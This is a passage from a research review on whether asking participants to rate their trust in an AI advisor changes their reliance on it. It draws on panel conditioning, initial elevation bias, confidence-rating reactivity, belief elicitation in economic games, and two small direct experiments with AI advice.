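Sturgis and colleagues found support for the hypothesis in British data, but their study was observational. Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas (2024), in *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes*, repeated the approach with 1,333 Australians who completed a survey on social cohesion every year from 2018 to 2021. They used a pair of questions on each of five themes. Over the four years, answers to the paired questions became more consistent with each other on social justice and acceptance of minorities, and less consistent on people's sense of worth. Consistency didn't clearly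 change on the other two themes.

Answers to individual questions didn't reliably become more stable from year to year either. Of 28 questions, 15 became more stable and 13 less, and only five of these trends were statistically significant. Pennay and colleagues concluded that there was little support for the hypothesis. However, their study had no comparison group of new respondents, and the pandemic began halfway through it. Nearly all the participants had belonged to the panel since its launch in 2016, so they were already practised respondents when the four surveys began.

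Even if answers had become more stable, the reason would have been unclear. Pennay and colleagues' participants gave the same answer in all four years to an average of 10.7 of the 28 questions. Some presumably held firm views, while others may have repeated a familiar answer without reconsidering it.

Studies disagree on whether people give fewer "don't know" answers as they gain survey experience. Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel (2013), in *Panel Conditioning in Difficult Attitudinal Questions*, found that new respondents chose "don't know" significantly more often than experienced ones, but the two groups' expressed opinions did not differ systematically. Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023), in *Panel Conditioning in A Probability-based Longitudinal study*, compared three groups with different amounts of experience in a German panel and found no decline in "don't know" answers. Experience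 may sometimes make people more willing to answer, but neither study suggests that it pushes their opinions in a particular direction.

### Asking more often

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by randomly assigning people to be questioned more or less often. Cornesse, Blom and colleagues (2023) did this in a German panel during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic (*Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency*). They invited 5,598 members to complete a ten-minute survey about the pandemic every week for 16 weeks, on top of the panel's regular survey every two months. Another 799 members received only the regular survey. About two-thirds of each weekly questionnaire repeated the previous week's questions, with small adjustments.

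Cornesse and colleagues then compared the two groups' answers to the regular survey. They found only minor conditioning, and only on questions directly related to the weekly surveys. This finding is less reassuring for a trust experiment than for a panel that covers many subjects, because every rating in a trust experiment concerns the same AI and is therefore directly related to the earlier questions. Even the newest members of the comparison group had already been invited to ten regular waves, so the experiment measured the effect of extra questions on people who were used to surveys.

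The Pew Research Center (2021) ran a similar experiment in its American panel around the 2020 election. It asked some randomly chosen members more often than others about the six subjects it thought most open to conditioning, three on following and discussing the news and three on political affiliation and activism. It also compared long-standing members with newer ones and checked voter turnout records. According to Pennay and colleagues' summary, Pew found no evidence of bias in news consumption, political discussion, party preference or voting, and only a slight rise in reported voter registration.

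Repeated measurement has had clearer effects on some behaviours. *Does involvement in a cohort study improve health and affect health inequalities?* (Quick, Böhnke and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial in which researchers measured some participants' physical activity three times over six months and others' only at the end. The odds of meeting the recommended exercise level were 1.5 times as high in the group measured three times. The groups did not differ significantly on a second measure, whether people exercised for at least 150 minutes a week.

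Cornesse and colleagues also describe a study by Bach and Eckman of unemployed people in an employment panel. Members became more likely to join government employment programmes, and the effect grew with each additional interview. Administrative records confirmed that they had joined. An interview about employment may have told people about programmes they didn't know existed, whereas a trust question gives a participant no comparable information about the AI.

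Burgard, Bosnjak and Wedderhoff (2020), in *Conditioning Effects in Panel Studies*, combined 154 comparisons of experienced and new respondents from 19 research reports. They included only sensitive questions, such as those about drug use or undeclared income, where they expected conditioning to be strongest. All the average effects were very small and none was statistically significant. Only 38 of the comparisons involved attitude questions.

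Burgard and colleagues also found smaller effects when interviews were further apart, especially for attitudes, which agrees with Halpern-Manners's experiment. The number of earlier interviews made no difference, but in about half the comparisons the experienced group had answered only once before, so we can learn little from these data about what happens after 20 or 30 repetitions. Some studies found medium or strong effects, in both directions.

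The type of question seems to matter more than how sensitive it is. In their conference paper *Moderators of Panel Conditioning in Sensitive Questions*, Burgard, Kasten and Bosnjak (2019) reported larger conditioning effects for knowledge questions than for other kinds. A trust rating is partly a knowledge question when participants are asked to take into account every problem so far, as Srinivasan and Thomason's were. Participants who know the question will return have a reason to remember how often the AI was right.

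### First ratings that run high

Diary studies have a different problem. For more than 50 years, researchers have noticed that people tend to report fewer symptoms and less distress after the first time they answer, even when nothing seems to have improved. The first answers may be too high, the later ones may be too low, or answering the questions may have made people feel better.

*Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports* (Shrout, Stadler and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which participants started answering at different times. In the first, law graduates and their partners reported their moods and physical symptoms around the time of the two-day bar examination. Most kept a diary for 44 days, beginning five weeks before the exam. Others gave their first report two weeks before the exam, the day before it or a week after it. The researchers assigned couples to these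 groups at random in the first two years of recruitment and put everyone in the diary group in the third year.

A week after the exam, the graduates who had kept a diary reported little anxiety, while those answering for the first time reported much more. The difference was 0.84 standard deviations in the morning and 0.58 in the evening. Those answering for the first time also reported more physical symptoms, by 0.88 standard deviations. These are large effects, but only 23 graduates gave their first report that day. The day before the exam, graduates answering for the first time reported no more anxiety than the diary keepers, but they did report more symptoms.

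In the second experiment, 246 pre-medical students were assigned to start a diary on one of seven days before an exam. First reports were again higher for morning anxiety (0.56) and physical symptoms (0.34), but not for evening anxiety. In the third, 870 students answered questions every two months during an academic year. The effects on what they reported about themselves were smaller, from 0.15 to 0.29. The median effects in the three experiments were 0.26, 0.34 and 0.16.

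Shrout and colleagues call the pattern initial elevation because they think the first answers are the inaccurate ones. In the diaries, anxiety rose as the exam approached and fell afterwards, as expected, but the first reports were higher than that curve. This argument is reasonable, but the random start dates can't prove it, because the first reports would also stand out if giving one report made everyone's later answers slightly too low. It seems implausible that graduates, many of them on holiday, would be so anxious a week after an exam, and this is the main reason to distrust the first reports.

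Two of the experiments also tested possible causes. Students who repeatedly rated their roommate's distress also gave higher first ratings, by 0.13 standard deviations. This counts against the explanation that answering questions changed how people felt, because such a change shouldn't produce the same pattern in ratings of somebody else, though the effect was small.

The other possible cause was that people treat a study as a conversation. They may first tell the researchers everything that seems relevant, including how stressful the past month has been, and afterwards report only what is new. In the fourth experiment, some students spent a week on a diary study, supposedly about health and run by a different researcher, before moving to the exam study. Their first reports in the exam study were not elevated, although a new conversation had begun. Students who started the exam study that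 day without an earlier diary did give elevated reports of anxiety and symptoms. Familiarity with the questions therefore seems a better explanation than conversational habits, but the groups were small and the students had chosen whether to join the health study.

Later research has not settled how common the effect is. *Bias in Self Reports* (2022) found it again for negative moods and health symptoms in three experiments with 5,285 people recruited online. *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect* (Cerino, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) examined several studies that asked people about their current mood during daily life and found no consistent elevation. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* found none with either type of scale.

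Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what people rated. In the bar exam study, the median effect for graduates and their partners was 0.54 for anxiety and physical symptoms but only 0.07 for feeling vigorous. There was essentially no effect on the number of hours graduates said they had studied. In another online experiment, with 3,329 people, ratings of personality and life satisfaction weren't noticeably higher the first time.

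### How it could look like lost trust

Initial elevation could mislead a trust study. Suppose two groups work through the same six problems with an AI, which gets only the second one wrong. One group rates its trust from 0 to 10 after every problem, and the other starts rating after the fourth. In both groups, true average trust stays at 6.5 throughout, but first ratings are half a point too high.

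| After problem | 1 | 2 (AI wrong) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual trust, both groups | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Ratings from the group asked throughout | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Ratings from the group asked from problem 4 | – | – | – | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The second group's ratings also fall by half a point, but between the fourth and fifth problems, when the AI made no mistake. A researcher with only the first group's ratings would probably misread the drop as a lasting loss of trust caused by the AI's mistake. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, this false drop has an effect size of d = 0.33, about the median effect in Shrout and colleagues' second experiment.

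Initial elevation can also exaggerate a real change. If the mistake had truly reduced trust by 0.2 points, the ratings would have fallen by 0.7. Shrout and colleagues made a similar calculation with their own data, in which physical symptoms fell by 0.18 standard deviations from the day before the exam to the day after it. If the earlier report had been the students' first, the fall would have looked nearly three times as large.

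The example assumes that trust ratings behave like reports of anxiety, but they may not. Shrout and colleagues measured moods, symptoms and study time, whereas trust is a favourable judgement of something outside the person. Favourable states also showed smaller and less consistent elevation.

The 12-item scale by Jian and colleagues could even produce the opposite error. If participants' first answers were 0.6 points too high on only the five unfavourable statements, reversing those answers and averaging all twelve would make the first trust score 0.25 points too low. Trust would then appear to grow between the first and second questionnaires, even if the participants' opinion of the AI had stayed the same.

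## Laboratory experiments that ask for a judgement on every trial

Someone working with an AI advisor may answer a trust question every minute, whereas panel members wait months between questions and diary keepers wait a day. Experiments on decision-making run at a similarly fast pace, with participants making hundreds of quick choices and rating their confidence that each one was correct. Researchers use these ratings to study metacognition, people's ability to judge their own thinking. Several experiments have found that people choose differently when they know they will have to give a rating afterward.

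### A confidence rating or a meaningless key press

In *Confidence ratings increase response thresholds in decision making* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023), 28 students saw 400 pictures of a rectangle that a jagged line split into an orange part and a blue part, and pressed a key to say which colour covered more area. The pictures came in four lists of 100. On two lists, students rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each decision. On the other two, they instead pressed whichever digit from 1 to 4 the computer had framed in red. Both tasks required the same key presses, but only the rating required students to think about whether they had been right. Students knew before each list which task they would do. They received no feedback and earned a small bonus for every correct decision.

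The students got 82% of the pictures right when they rated their confidence and 79% when they did not. Their median time to choose a colour was 1.74 seconds with ratings and 1.52 without. The rating scale appeared after they chose, so the extra 0.22 seconds does not include time spent on the rating.

In a second experiment, 28 new students judged which of two circles contained more dots. They got 87% right and took 1.06 seconds with ratings, compared with 85% and 0.94 seconds without.

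Li and colleagues report effect sizes of about 0.5 for accuracy and 0.8 to 0.9 for response time. These are not comparable with the figures from the randomised trials above, because Li and colleagues divided each difference by how much the effect varied between students, rather than by how much the students' scores varied, which is the usual method. The usual method gives effects of about 0.3 for accuracy and 0.4 for response time in the first experiment, similar to the laboratory average that Wood and colleagues found for questions about intentions.

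### Caution or distraction

Li and colleagues considered two reasons why the ratings might slow people down. Preparing to give a rating could be a second task that distracts people from the first, or being asked repeatedly whether they are sure could remind people that they might be wrong and make them more cautious. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers used the drift-diffusion model, a mathematical description of how people make quick choices between two options.

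The model treats a decision as a running total of evidence. Looking at the rectangle, a student picks up one scrap of evidence after another. The scraps favour the correct colour on average, but they are noisy, so the total wanders on its way up or down. The student chooses orange when the total reaches an upper threshold and blue when it reaches a lower one. Three quantities matter here:

- The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which evidence builds up in favour of the correct answer.
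- The threshold separation, a, is the distance between the two thresholds, and so reflects how much evidence the student wants before choosing.
- The non-decision time is the time spent on everything else, such as taking in the picture and pressing the key.

If the total starts halfway between the thresholds and the noise has a standard size of 1, the probability of a correct choice is 1 / (1 + e^(−va)). The average time to reach a threshold is (a / 2v) × tanh(va / 2), and the average response time is this plus the non-decision time. The table shows what these formulas predict for an invented student and how the predictions change when one quantity changes.

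| | Correct | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (v = 0.80, a = 2.00, non-decision time 0.50 s) | 83% | 1.33 s |
| Higher threshold (a = 2.26) | 86% | 1.51 s |
| Slower build-up of evidence (v = 0.68) | 80% | 1.37 s |
| Longer non-decision time (0.68 s) | 83% | 1.51 s |

All three changes make the student slower, but only the higher threshold also makes her more accurate. A cautious student waits for more evidence, so noise is less likely to make her reach the wrong threshold. Distraction would either worsen the evidence she gathers, which would lower her accuracy, or slow her key press, which would leave her accuracy unchanged.

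When Li and colleagues fitted the model to their data, the threshold separation was 0.26 higher with ratings in the first experiment (95% interval 0.18 to 0.35) and 0.22 higher in the second. Neither the drift rate nor the non-decision time changed detectably. The table's second row uses this 0.26 increase, and its predicted increases of about three percentage points in accuracy and 0.18 seconds in response time are close to the students' results.

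This is good reason to think that the students waited for more evidence, but it does not establish why. Li and colleagues did not measure feelings of doubt, and they also suggest that ratings may make people more engaged in the task. A student who finds rating her confidence more interesting than pressing a framed digit might look at the pictures more carefully without feeling less sure of herself.

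### The dispute over accuracy

In most studies, confidence ratings slow people down, but findings on accuracy are mixed. Li and colleagues cite two earlier studies by Baranski and Petrusic, in which people made simple perceptual comparisons, such as judging which of two lines was longer. Ratings made participants slower but not significantly more accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that those experiments had more trials, so tired participants may have benefited less from the extra time.

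A larger experiment also found an improvement in accuracy, at least for some people. In *Diminished reactivity effect of confidence rating on perceptual decision-making in depression*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the orange and blue task to 97 healthy people and 94 patients with depression, all aged between 14 and 25. Ratings slowed the healthy group by an average of 45 milliseconds and the patients by 72. Accuracy rose from 72.0% to 74.9% in the healthy group, but the patients' change from 71.1% to 72.1% was not significant.

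Thresholds rose by about the same amount in both groups. Using each group's average estimates, the formula above predicts that the higher thresholds alone should have improved accuracy by only about one percentage point in each group. The rest of the healthy group's gain would have to come from a higher drift rate, meaning that they gathered better evidence as well as more of it. Zhang and colleagues found a higher drift rate with ratings when they compared healthy participants' individual estimates, but not when they compared group-level estimates. Ratings therefore seem to increase caution more consistently than drift rate, and the added caution may not improve accuracy much by itself.

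Wei Lei co-wrote both of these papers and an earlier one that found the same improvement on the same kind of task, so the three results are not fully independent. Another team found no improvement. In the second of three experiments in *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* (Double and Birney, 2024), students judged which of two squares contained more dots. They got 79.8% right when they rated their confidence after each decision and 79.2% when they gave no rating, and their response times were practically identical.

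One possible reason is that the dots in this experiment disappeared after 0.16 seconds. Li and colleagues left each picture on the screen until the student chose, so a student who waited longer could see more. A cautious student who can only remember the dots gains less by waiting.

Double and Birney also had students decide and rate their confidence in a single step, by choosing between "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" and "definitely right". Accuracy fell to 71.3%, and responses were about 0.3 seconds slower. In a third experiment, with 80 students, the harm disappeared when the options appeared 4.5 seconds after the dots, by which time people had presumably made up their minds. The harm therefore came from having to judge the dots and one's own certainty at the same moment, not from the number of options. An AI study that combined its questions like this, for example by offering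 "definitely follow the advice" and "maybe follow the advice", could disturb decisions more than one that asked for a rating afterwards.

### Effects that outlast the ratings

People rate their confidence after making a decision, so the rating can influence that decision only if they expect it or if earlier ratings have changed how they approach the task. *The Effect of Confidence Rating on a Primary Visual Task* (Bonder and Gopher, 2019) tested whether such a change continues once the ratings stop.

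In one experiment, 44 students looked for a small gap in the left or right side of a square that flashed for 0.08 seconds. During 200 practice trials, one group rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. A second group waited 1.5 seconds instead, the average time a rating took. A third group continued without rating or waiting. All three groups then did 400 more trials with no ratings or added waits. Everyone learned after each trial whether they had been right, as participants in many AI-advice experiments do.

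In the 400 later trials, the students who had rated their confidence were more accurate than the group that had gone straight on (p = 0.036). They were no slower when they answered correctly but took longer over their errors, which suggests that they hesitated when the gap was hard to see. The comparison with the group that had waited is more informative because it separates the effect of rating from the effect of a pause, but the evidence for an advantage there was slightly weaker (p = 0.053). These results are suggestive at best, because each group had only 14 or 15 students and one group's results came from an earlier study.

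If the effect does carry over, experiments in which the same people alternate between rating and not rating can underestimate it. Students in Li and colleagues' experiments, for example, may have stayed somewhat cautious on the lists without ratings. Carry-over could also help explain why Double and Birney found no effect of ratings given after the decision, since their students alternated too. A test of trust questions would avoid this problem by having one group rate the AI and a separate group not rate it.

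### When ratings help and when they harm

On harder tasks, confidence ratings can have opposite effects on different people. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) reviews several experiments with Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people find the missing piece of a visual pattern. In one experiment, students who rated their confidence after each puzzle solved more puzzles than students who did not. In another, with older adults, ratings made no difference on average. But people who had said beforehand that they were good at reasoning did better with ratings, and people with little faith in their reasoning did worse. This held after the researchers accounted for participants' reasoning ability.

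The explanation in Double and Birney's review is that giving a rating directs people's attention to whatever they base it on. A person asked how confident she is may think about the puzzle she has just done, or about whether she is generally good at puzzles. The question may lead her to persist with the hard ones if she thinks she is good at puzzles, and may discourage her if she thinks she isn't.

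The wording of a question seems to affect what people think about when they answer it. In one of the reviewed experiments, people doing puzzles rated how confident they were that two squares were the same colour. Although this question was unrelated to the puzzles, it still changed their performance, again depending on their faith in their own reasoning. Performance did not change when the unrelated question left out the word "confident", and replacing "confident" with "likely" in an ordinary rating about the puzzles also weakened the effect. The word "trust" might similarly make participants think of their general opinion of AI instead of the record of the system they are using. A question such as "How many of the next ten answers do you expect the AI to get right?" would probably do this less, although it measures expected performance, which is only one part of trust.

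Memory experiments fit the same explanation. People study pairs of words and rate how likely they are to remember each pair. On average, rating slightly improves memory for related pairs, such as "doctor" and "nurse", and has no effect on unrelated pairs. To rate a related pair, people think about how the words are connected, which helps them remember it later. Rating does harm when it draws attention away from what people need to do the task. In five experiments the review describes, rating made people remember fewer unrelated pairs when the list also contained related ones, apparently because they spent their study time on the easier pairs.

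Rating their confidence can also make people worse at judging their overall performance. In an experiment from the same review, participants predicted how well they would do on a reasoning task and estimated afterwards how well they had done. Those who rated their confidence during the task gave less accurate estimates, which stayed closer to their predictions. This is a reason to doubt that regular trust questions would simply help people track an AI's mistakes better. The questions might also pull people back towards what they believed about AI before the session.

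In a 2018 doctoral thesis, *Reactivity to Confidence Ratings During Reasoning and Problem Solving*, Double found that confidence ratings given before each problem also improved performance. The timing matters because an AI study may ask about confidence before showing the advice, after it or both.

Double and Birney recommend running experiments both with and without ratings, but they note that equal averages in the two versions, like those of the older adults, can hide opposite effects.

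### Stating beliefs about a partner

Experimental economists have people play games for money and often ask them to predict what the other players will do, which is called belief elicitation. These predictions are closer to trust ratings than confidence ratings are, in that they are judgements of others rather than of a person's own answers. Some economists have tested whether asking for them changes how people play.

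A typical trust game works like the investment game with an AI described earlier, except that a second person receives the tripled sum and decides how much to send back. If the first player sends 10 dollars and gets 15 back, both gain, but the second player could keep all 30.

Guerra and Zizzo (2002), in *Trust Responsiveness and Beliefs*, used two simple trust games to study trust responsiveness, people's tendency to honour trust because they believe someone has placed it in them. In one condition players did not state their beliefs, in another they stated them privately, and in a third they stated them and the experimenters passed on a summary. As far as Guerra and Zizzo could tell, trust responsiveness was robust in all three.

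This is reassuring, but it concerns the player who receives the trust. A person deciding whether to take an AI's advice is in the position of the first player, who decides whether to trust. Also, trust responsiveness is a link between belief and action, so Guerra and Zizzo could measure it only indirectly among players who never stated their beliefs.

Public-goods games provide more evidence on how asking for a judgement affects the decision to risk money on other people. In a typical version, four players each receive 10 dollars and choose how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 20 dollars. But each dollar a player puts in brings her only 50 cents back, so she always earns more by keeping her money and sharing in what the others give, which economists call free riding. A player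 who keeps her 10 dollars while the other three contribute everything ends up with 25.

In *Thinking like a game theorist*, Croson (2000) found that players in a public-goods game contributed significantly less if they were asked to predict what the others would contribute. A second experiment used a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. Players who stated their beliefs about the other player chose betrayal significantly more often. Thinking about others' choices may have helped people see that selfishness earned them more. By the end of the public-goods game, both groups were contributing similar small amounts, so asking may have led people sooner to a strategy that the others learned through experience.

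In *Thinking Like a Game Theorist*, a comment on Croson's paper, Wilcox and Feltovich reported that they did not find the effect in a similar experiment. They considered several small differences between the experiments as possible explanations, but found none completely satisfying.

Gächter and Renner (2010), in *The effects of (incentivized) belief elicitation in public goods experiments*, found a change in the opposite direction. Some players were paid for accurately predicting others' contributions, some made predictions without pay, and some made none. Players paid for accuracy tended to contribute more than the other two groups. Their predictions were also more accurate, and their contributions rose slightly more steeply with what they expected others to give.

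| Experiment | Compared with players who made no predictions |
|---|---|
| Croson, public-goods game | Contributed less |
| Croson, prisoner's dilemma | Betrayed more often |
| Wilcox and Feltovich, public-goods game | Did not contribute less |
| Gächter and Renner, public-goods game, paid predictions | Tended to contribute more |

Differences in payoffs or instructions may explain these results, but nobody has shown which differences matter. Predicting how much the others will give has at least two effects on a player. It makes her think about their contributions, which could encourage her to match a generous group, and about her own best response, which is to give nothing. Small changes in the game could alter which effect is stronger.

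Paying for accurate predictions is another difference from most trust studies. Researchers can pay someone for correctly predicting a contribution because they can check the prediction, but they cannot check whether "7 out of 10" is the right amount of trust. An unpaid trust rating is therefore more like the unpaid predictions in Gächter and Renner's experiment than the paid ones, which raised contributions.

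### Judging oneself and judging an advisor

The participants in the confidence experiments had no advisor, so if they felt unsure, they could only look at the picture for longer. A doctor with an AI assistant can also take its advice. Zhang and colleagues mention that people who doubt a recent decision may look for a second opinion. If rating her own confidence makes the doctor doubt her diagnoses, she may switch to the AI's more often.

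She could also become more cautious about every final decision, including the decision to accept the AI's answer. She would then spend longer checking its diagnosis against the patient's symptoms and catch more of its mistakes. Which of these happens probably depends on whether she has anything to check the answer against. Rereading a case description that stays on the screen can help her, but more time will not help if the question is about a fact she does not know. In that case, doubt about her own answer is a good reason to accept the AI's.

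A doctor who has to say after every case how much she trusts the AI assistant may start to doubt it, just as the students apparently started to doubt themselves. This would tend to make her rely on it less. But the public-goods experiments suggest that asking about somebody else's behaviour may not always push people in the same direction.

Many studies ask participants to rate both their confidence in their own answer and their trust in the AI, and one rating may affect the other. In research described in Double and Birney's review, people did not normally judge a peer's performance by the clues they used for their own, such as how much effort a problem took, but they did after first judging their own performance. Similarly, a participant who has just rated her confidence as low because a problem felt hard might assume it was hard for the AI too, and trust its answer less. This could be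 a mistake, since problems that are hard for people are often easy for an AI.

Confidence ratings could change measured reliance without changing anyone's willingness to take advice. Suppose a participant answers 1,000 two-option problems with help from an AI that gets 800 right, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If 79% of her first answers are correct, as they were without ratings in Li and colleagues' first experiment, she will disagree with the AI on 326 problems, and the AI will be right on 168 of them (52%). If confidence ratings raise her accuracy to 82%, she will disagree on 308 problems, and the AI will be right on 144 (47%). If in both cases she switches to the AI's answer in 70% of the disagreements where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong, her overall switch rate will fall from 51% to 49%, only because the AI is right in a smaller share of the disagreements.

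## Direct tests of trust questions in studies of AI advisors

In two studies, researchers gave people an AI advisor and asked only some of them how much they trusted it. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, ran an experiment specifically to test the effect of asking, and knew of no earlier one. Srinivasan and Thomason made a similar comparison as a side check on their main study. Neither study found that asking changed what people did, but both were small enough to miss an effect of the size found in other fields.

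### One trust question before a block of puzzles

Schrills and colleagues recruited 149 British residents online and gave them visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed five pictures of coloured shapes, four of which followed a hidden rule, such as red objects always being above blue ones. Participants had to pick the picture that broke the rule. The rule stayed the same for ten puzzles in a row, and then the researchers revealed it.

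On most puzzles, a line of text named the picture the AI recommended. Participants could check the recommendation by comparing the pictures themselves, but this took time and effort. The researchers told everyone that the AI was right 80% of the time, and it was right that often in 20 practice puzzles. Participants then solved ten puzzles alone, followed by a block of 30 with the AI's help and a block of 20 more.

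A control group of 23 people never rated their trust. Everyone else rated it once, either just before the block of 30 (59 people) or just before the block of 20 (67 people). Some answered a single question, "How much do you trust the system?", and others completed the 12-item scale by Jian and colleagues. Schrills and colleagues, who registered the study in advance, expected people who had rated their trust to rely on the AI less, because thinking about their own attitudes might make them slower and less sure of their decisions. They also expected the 12-item scale to have a larger effect than the single question.

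Schrills and colleagues measured reliance by how often participants picked the AI's picture, using Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Someone choosing at random among five pictures would match the AI one time in five, so the chance agreement is 0.20. A participant who picks the AI's picture in 24 out of 30 puzzles has a kappa of (0.80 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 0.75, which Schrills and colleagues would report as 75%.

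Agreement barely differed between the groups. In the block of 30, it averaged 75.5% in the control group and 75.8% in both the single-question and the 12-item groups. In the block of 20, it averaged 79.5% in the control group, 81.6% in the single-question groups and 81.5% in the 12-item groups. The time people took did not clearly differ either.

### Sorting people by whether they had answered yet

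The comparison for the block of 30 wrongly counts everyone outside the control group as having rated their trust. Of those 126 people, 67 did not see the trust question until the block was over. Until then they were like the control group, so including them would shrink any measured effect by more than half.

The published group averages allow a better comparison, between people who had already answered and people who had not. The intervals below are rough because they are calculated from group averages and standard deviations, not from individual results.

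| Agreement with the AI (kappa) | Asked | Not asked | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block of 30 | 74.7% (59 people) | 76.5% (90 people) | −1.8 points (−8 to +5) |
| Block of 20 | 81.5% (126 people) | 79.5% (23 people) | +2.0 points (−7 to +11) |
| Rise between blocks, people asked in between and control group | 5.1 points (67 people) | 4.0 points (23 people) | +1.1 points (−6 to +8) |

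The bottom row compares each person with their own earlier performance, which removes some of the noise from differences between people. Agreement rose by about four points among people who never saw a trust question, and by only slightly more among those who answered one between the blocks.

The interval for the block of 30 is about −0.42 to +0.24 as a standardised effect size. A trust question therefore probably didn't increase agreement by as much as 0.38, the average effect in laboratory studies of other behaviours. It could have reduced agreement by that much, and Schrills and colleagues had predicted a reduction.

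Schrills and colleagues did find one significant difference, in line with their prediction that early trust questions would reduce reliance more. Agreement was 74.7% in the block after the early question and 81.9% in the block after the late one (d = 0.39). But this compares the first block with the second, and agreement rose over the session in every group. The people who answered early had reached 81.2% by the second block. The researchers acknowledge that the general rise may explain the difference.

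### An AI that was never wrong

The researchers described the AI as 80% reliable, but it was right on all 50 puzzles in the two main blocks. Participants therefore could not over-rely on it, so the experiment could only test whether a trust question makes people reject good advice.

It also means that agreement was a diluted measure of reliance, because a participant who ignored the AI and solved the puzzle herself still picked the same picture as the AI. People solved about 60% of the puzzles without help. Suppose a participant would get 60 out of 100 puzzles right alone and never abandons those answers, so that only the other 40 depend on whether she follows the AI. A kappa of 76% means that she picks the AI's picture about 81 times, so she follows it on 21 of those 40. If a trust question reduced this to 16, her kappa would fall to 70%. The experiment could easily have missed this six-point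 drop in kappa, even though her reliance would have fallen substantially, from 52% to 40% of the puzzles where it mattered.

More caution might not reduce agreement with the AI. A more careful participant in the puzzle experiment would check the AI's picture, find that it did break the rule, and accept the recommendation, but she would take longer. In the confidence experiments by Li and colleagues, rating their own certainty seemed to make students wait for more evidence, and they took about 14% longer with ratings. A slowdown that large seems unlikely in the puzzle experiment. In the block of 30 puzzles, people who had already rated their trust took about 9% less time than those who had not, with a rough interval from 27% less to 10% more. However, the students rated their confidence after every picture, whereas these participants answered about trust once, before the 30 puzzles.

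Participants also seem to have believed what the researchers told them more than what they saw. After 50 correct recommendations in a row, they estimated on average that the AI was right 73% of the time, and only 48 of the 149 participants estimated above 80%. Schrills and colleagues suggest that people expected some errors and looked for them after a run of correct answers.

Everyone in this experiment had already heard how reliable the AI was and had practised with it, so the trust question had less chance to create a new opinion. An experiment that gave no accuracy figure for the AI would better test the theory that people have no opinion of an AI until somebody asks for one.

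Participants may also have had little reason to care whether the AI was right. They earned a bonus only if they got more than 90% of the puzzles right, and Schrills and colleagues thought this target might have seemed out of reach. If it did, participants would have lost nothing when the AI was wrong, so they would not have needed to trust it.

### Whether trust predicted agreement

Schrills and colleagues also suggest that trust may have had little influence on behaviour in this task, which would explain why drawing attention to it did not change behaviour. They describe the correlations between trust and reliance as "notably low", but they also report moderate correlations of 0.45 for the single question and 0.42 for the 12-item scale. A correlation of 0.45 means that differences in trust ratings account for about 20% of the variation in agreement.

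Schrills and colleagues base their case for a weak link between trust and agreement partly on regressions, which fit a line to predict agreement from other measurements. With trust as the only predictor, the line explained about 0.1% of the variation in agreement. However, they had fixed the line to predict 80% agreement, the AI's announced reliability, for someone with a trust score of zero. Actual agreement averaged 78%, and trust averaged 3.9 out of 6. A line that starts at 80% and passes close to 78% at the average trust score is almost flat, even if people with more trust agree with the AI much more often. The correlations are a better guide, and they weaken the argument that trust was irrelevant to the task.

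All these correlations come from people who had answered a trust question, and answering it might itself have strengthened the link, as purchase surveys did in Chandon and colleagues' study. To examine a related possibility, Schrills and colleagues assigned the control group simulated trust scores, drawn at random from a distribution that matched that of the real scores. The simulated scores can't show how closely the control group's trust guided their decisions, because they were unrelated to each person's actual trust.

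The study could instead have used participants' estimates of the AI's reliability, which everyone gave at the end. Across the whole sample, these estimates correlated with agreement at 0.37. If trust questions make people act more in line with their opinion of the AI, the correlation should be higher among people who answered a trust question than in the control group. But the control group had only 23 people, too few for a useful comparison. In a group that size, a measured correlation of 0.37 would be compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.68.

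### Thirty ratings or none

Participants in the puzzle experiment rated their trust at most once, so it did not test repetition. Srinivasan and Thomason provide the closest test of repetition. On their science questions, they compared people who rated their trust after each of the 30 problems with people who never rated it. The figures below cover only the problems on which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

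| | Rated trust after every problem | Never rated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 48.6% | 49.9% |
| Over-reliance | 34.8% | 37.2% |
| Under-reliance | 40.7% | 42.0% |
| Final answer correct | 61.9% | 60.2% |

Srinivasan and Thomason concluded that people perform about the same whether or not they are asked for ratings. Their comparison avoids two problems with the puzzle experiment. In their study, the AI was wrong on 29% of the problems, so people could over-rely on it, and the switch rate excludes cases where participants had already reached the AI's answer on their own.

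The weakness is the small sample, about 30 people for each version of the task. Srinivasan and Thomason give no confidence interval or significance test for this comparison, but other figures in the paper allow a rough estimate. Participants got 67% of the questions right alone and the AI got 71% right, so on two-option questions they would disagree about 43% of the time, or on 13 problems per person. If people also vary moderately in how willing they are to switch, the 95% interval for the difference in switch rates runs from about 12 points lower with ratings to 9 points higher. Over-reliance depends only on disagreements where the AI was wrong, about six per person, so its interval is wider, from about 15 points lower to 10 points higher.

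All the differences point towards slightly better decisions among people who rated their trust. This would fit the confidence experiments in which ratings improved accuracy, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Even the 1.3-point gap in switch rates may be mostly unrelated to the trust question. The figures imply that the AI was right in about 56% of the disagreements in the group that gave ratings and about 60% in the other group. People switch more often when the AI is right, so this difference alone would raise the switch rate in the group without ratings. If the AI had been right equally often in both groups' disagreements, the gap would nearly disappear.

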